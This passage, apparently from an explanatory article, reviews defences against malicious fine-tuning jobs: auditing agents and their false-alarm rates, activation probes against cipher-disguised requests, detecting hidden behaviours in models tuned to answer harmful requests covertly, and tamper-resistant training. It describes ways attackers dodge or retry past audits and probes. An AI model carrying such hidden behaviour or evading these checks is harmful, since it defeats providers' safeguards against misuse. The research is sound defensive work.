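These figures are uncertain because a 1% false-alarm rate among 100 audits is a single false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for one in 100 runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 100 audits covered only five harmless models. A single harmless job with a high score can also change the detection rate drastically. When the agent had every tool except the ability to run code, it detected 59.5% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 4.2% at 1%.

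Combining audits seems to give steadier results. Egler and colleagues had a lead agent review ten separate audits of the same job, using only the file and the two models. It detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, while one agent with the same tools detected 5.6%. This approach takes at least ten times as much auditing.

Some false alarms were partly justified. One of the harmless models, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request. Whether to block such a model is a policy question, because its owner has done nothing wrong but the model's safeguards are weaker than before.

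Attackers will also adapt, perhaps by filling a file with distractions or with assurances to the auditor that the data is safe. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### What would these error rates mean for 100,000 jobs?

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Providers don't publish the share of malicious jobs, so suppose that 100 jobs out of 100,000 are malicious. The agent's figures then give

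attackers caught: 100 × 0.562 ≈ 56

honest customers stopped: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

The provider would stop about 1,055 jobs, only 5.3% of them malicious. It would turn away roughly 18 honest customers for every attacker it caught, and 44 attackers would get through. The next table shows the same calculation for other settings that Egler and colleagues measured.

| Check | Attackers caught, out of 100 | Honest customers stopped, out of 99,900 | Malicious share of stopped jobs |
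|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, 1% false alarms | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| Agent with all tools, 1% false alarms | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| Agent with all tools, 5% false alarms | 60 | 4,995 | 1.2% |

Accepting five times as many false alarms would catch only four more attackers. The uncertainty in the 1% figure matters much more, because the provider would stop about 25 honest customers at one end of its confidence interval and about 5,400 at the other.

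The lead agent raised no false alarms, which would be far better if it held up, but a test with five harmless models is too small to show that it would. A true false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would probably not show up in that test, and it would still stop about 100 honest customers.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 43.8% chance of escaping the audit, an attacker who submitted three jobs would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.562³, or about 82%. Real attempts are not independent, since the agent catches some attacks much more reliably than others. Still, a provider that audits jobs would also want to track accounts that repeatedly fail, because retrying can improve an attacker's odds.

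False alarms are easier to manage if an alarm leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. OpenAI's figures from April 2024 imply a rate of nearly 900 models a day. At that rate, 100,000 jobs would take about 111 days and produce fewer than ten alarms a day. A small team could review those, but it would have to read customers' private data, and most of those customers would be honest.

### Reading the model's internal activations

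Every check so far relies on text that a person could also read. A provider that hosts a model can look further inside it. While a model processes a request, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text at each stage of the calculation. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind computes

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ, as in the DPO loss, keeps the result between 0 and 1. A probe costs very little to run because the model has already computed h.

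This approach suits attacks that disguise harmful requests, because the tuned model must decode a request to answer it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested it on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The probe correctly classified at least 96.8% of the prompts in each test set, and more than 99% in all but one. Some sets used disguises that were absent from its training data. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged almost none of the disguised requests.

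The probe had to be trained on several fine-tuned models, some of them malicious. A probe trained only on plainly worded requests did poorly on disguised ones. The researchers did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to defeat it, and they left the attack by Davies and colleagues to future work. The probe also works only once customers are using the model, so it would not replace a test before release.

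Fine-tuning can make a probe less accurate even when nobody intends it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes and then fine-tuned the models in ordinary ways. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of tuning. Compressing the models to make them cheaper to run caused such a drop in only 1.9% of cases. Probes for private data were affected most, followed by probes for harmful requests.

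Duan repaired the loss by realigning the tuned model's activations with the original's. This needed no new labelled examples and restored all 111 of the damaged probes that required it. A company that hosts fine-tuning has both models and could do the same after every job. But the customers in this experiment were not trying to fool the probe.

Other researchers compare activations before and after tuning to decide whether a model should be released. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) used this comparison to detect models whose training data included harmful medical advice. On a very small model, the method separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Sampling the model's answers did not reveal the contamination until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. Harmless changes of style did not cause false alarms.

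Parekh's results were weaker on some other models, and all the models had about two billion weights or fewer. The experiments also covered mostly one kind of harmful data. The alarm threshold allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, it would stop around 2,500 honest customers in the example of 100,000 jobs.

A tuned model can help audit itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a tuned model describe what it has learned. They applied it to nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had been tuned to answer disguised harmful requests and behave normally otherwise. Given five guesses for each model, the method identified the hidden behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and it succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models. This rate isn't comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because they did not measure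 false alarms on honest customers' models in this test.

### Changing the training itself

Instead of looking for bad jobs, a provider could make every job less harmful. The simplest way is to add its own examples of refusals to the customer's file. Training then minimises

customer's examples: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ) + provider's refusals: Σⱼ −log p(rⱼ | xⱼ)

where each rⱼ is a refusal of a harmful request xⱼ. The second sum rewards the model for refusing.

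Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Customer's data | Harmfulness rate before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with added safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| 10 examples, none openly harmful | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 added) |

The safety examples prevented most of the damage from the two attacks, but a rate of 23.0% still means about 76 fully harmful answers out of 330, compared with 6 before tuning. For the openly harmful data, the first 50 safety examples lowered the rate to 26.4%, and the next 50 lowered it by only another 3.4 points.

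On Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples did no better than 250. Even 1,000 was a small share of that much larger dataset, so a provider might need to add examples in proportion to the size of the customer's file. That would make training more expensive and could make the model refuse more than the customer wants. Qi and colleagues did not measure either effect. They suggest that the original refusals were stronger because OpenAI had built them with reinforcement learning, and that a few added examples can't be expected to replace that training.

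A more ambitious idea is to train the original model so that later tuning cannot easily remove its refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by attacking 21 models with public weights in nine ways, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

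All 21 models failed against at least one attack. On StrongREJECT, the scale that Murphy and colleagues used, the worst attack on each model raised its score above 0.74 out of 1 while lowering its general knowledge score by no more than 10%. Hardening models largely failed as well. Hossain and colleagues write that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but that outside testers have found it lasts several hundred at most.

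These results are a worst case for a closed model. The attackers held the weights and could choose any training method, whereas a customer of a fine-tuning API chooses only a training file and a few settings. A defence that fails after several hundred training steps might still be useful if the provider limits the number of steps. No test of hardened training on a closed provider's service has settled whether it would be.

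Companies that host the training can also use defences that are useless for public weights, because anyone who downloads a model can choose not to apply them. They can limit how much training changes the model, repair it afterwards or place a separate classifier in front of it. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) found that existing defences built into small models worked when requests were plainly worded but often failed when the requests were disguised. A separate classifier let through at most 8.1% of harmful requests in any of the paper's tests, and usually less than 1%.

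Jiang and Pan thought a separate classifier used too much memory, so they trained the model itself to judge each request and its own partly written answer. This outperformed earlier defences. For a closed provider, though, a separate classifier may be worth the extra memory because tuning the main model doesn't change the classifier.

Combining several defences is probably better than choosing one. In their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that a defence built for one stage of the process rarely worked against attacks at another.

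### Which remedies have providers adopted?

The providers have publicly adopted only the older checks: file screening, tests of finished models and usage monitoring. Their tuning documents do not mention auditing agents, probes on tuned models, compulsory safety examples or hardened training.

Providers may use some of these methods without announcing it. Anthropic's undisclosed tuning technique for Claude 3 Haiku could have included added safety examples. If OpenAI has learned to recognise the training pattern of one published attack, as Yoon and colleagues suspect, it may already check more than individual examples.

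Companies that sell AI models have at least taken an interest in the research. Of the three people who developed the auditing agent, Nicholas Carlini worked at Anthropic and John Schulman at Thinking Machines Lab. Anthropic also paid for part of the work on probes against disguised requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) shows similar interest in using probes on Google's models, but it is not evidence that Google runs them on models its customers have fine-tuned.

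Egler and colleagues do not consider their agent ready for production. They want it to catch more attacks, raise fewer false alarms and cost less, and they published its code so others could work on it.
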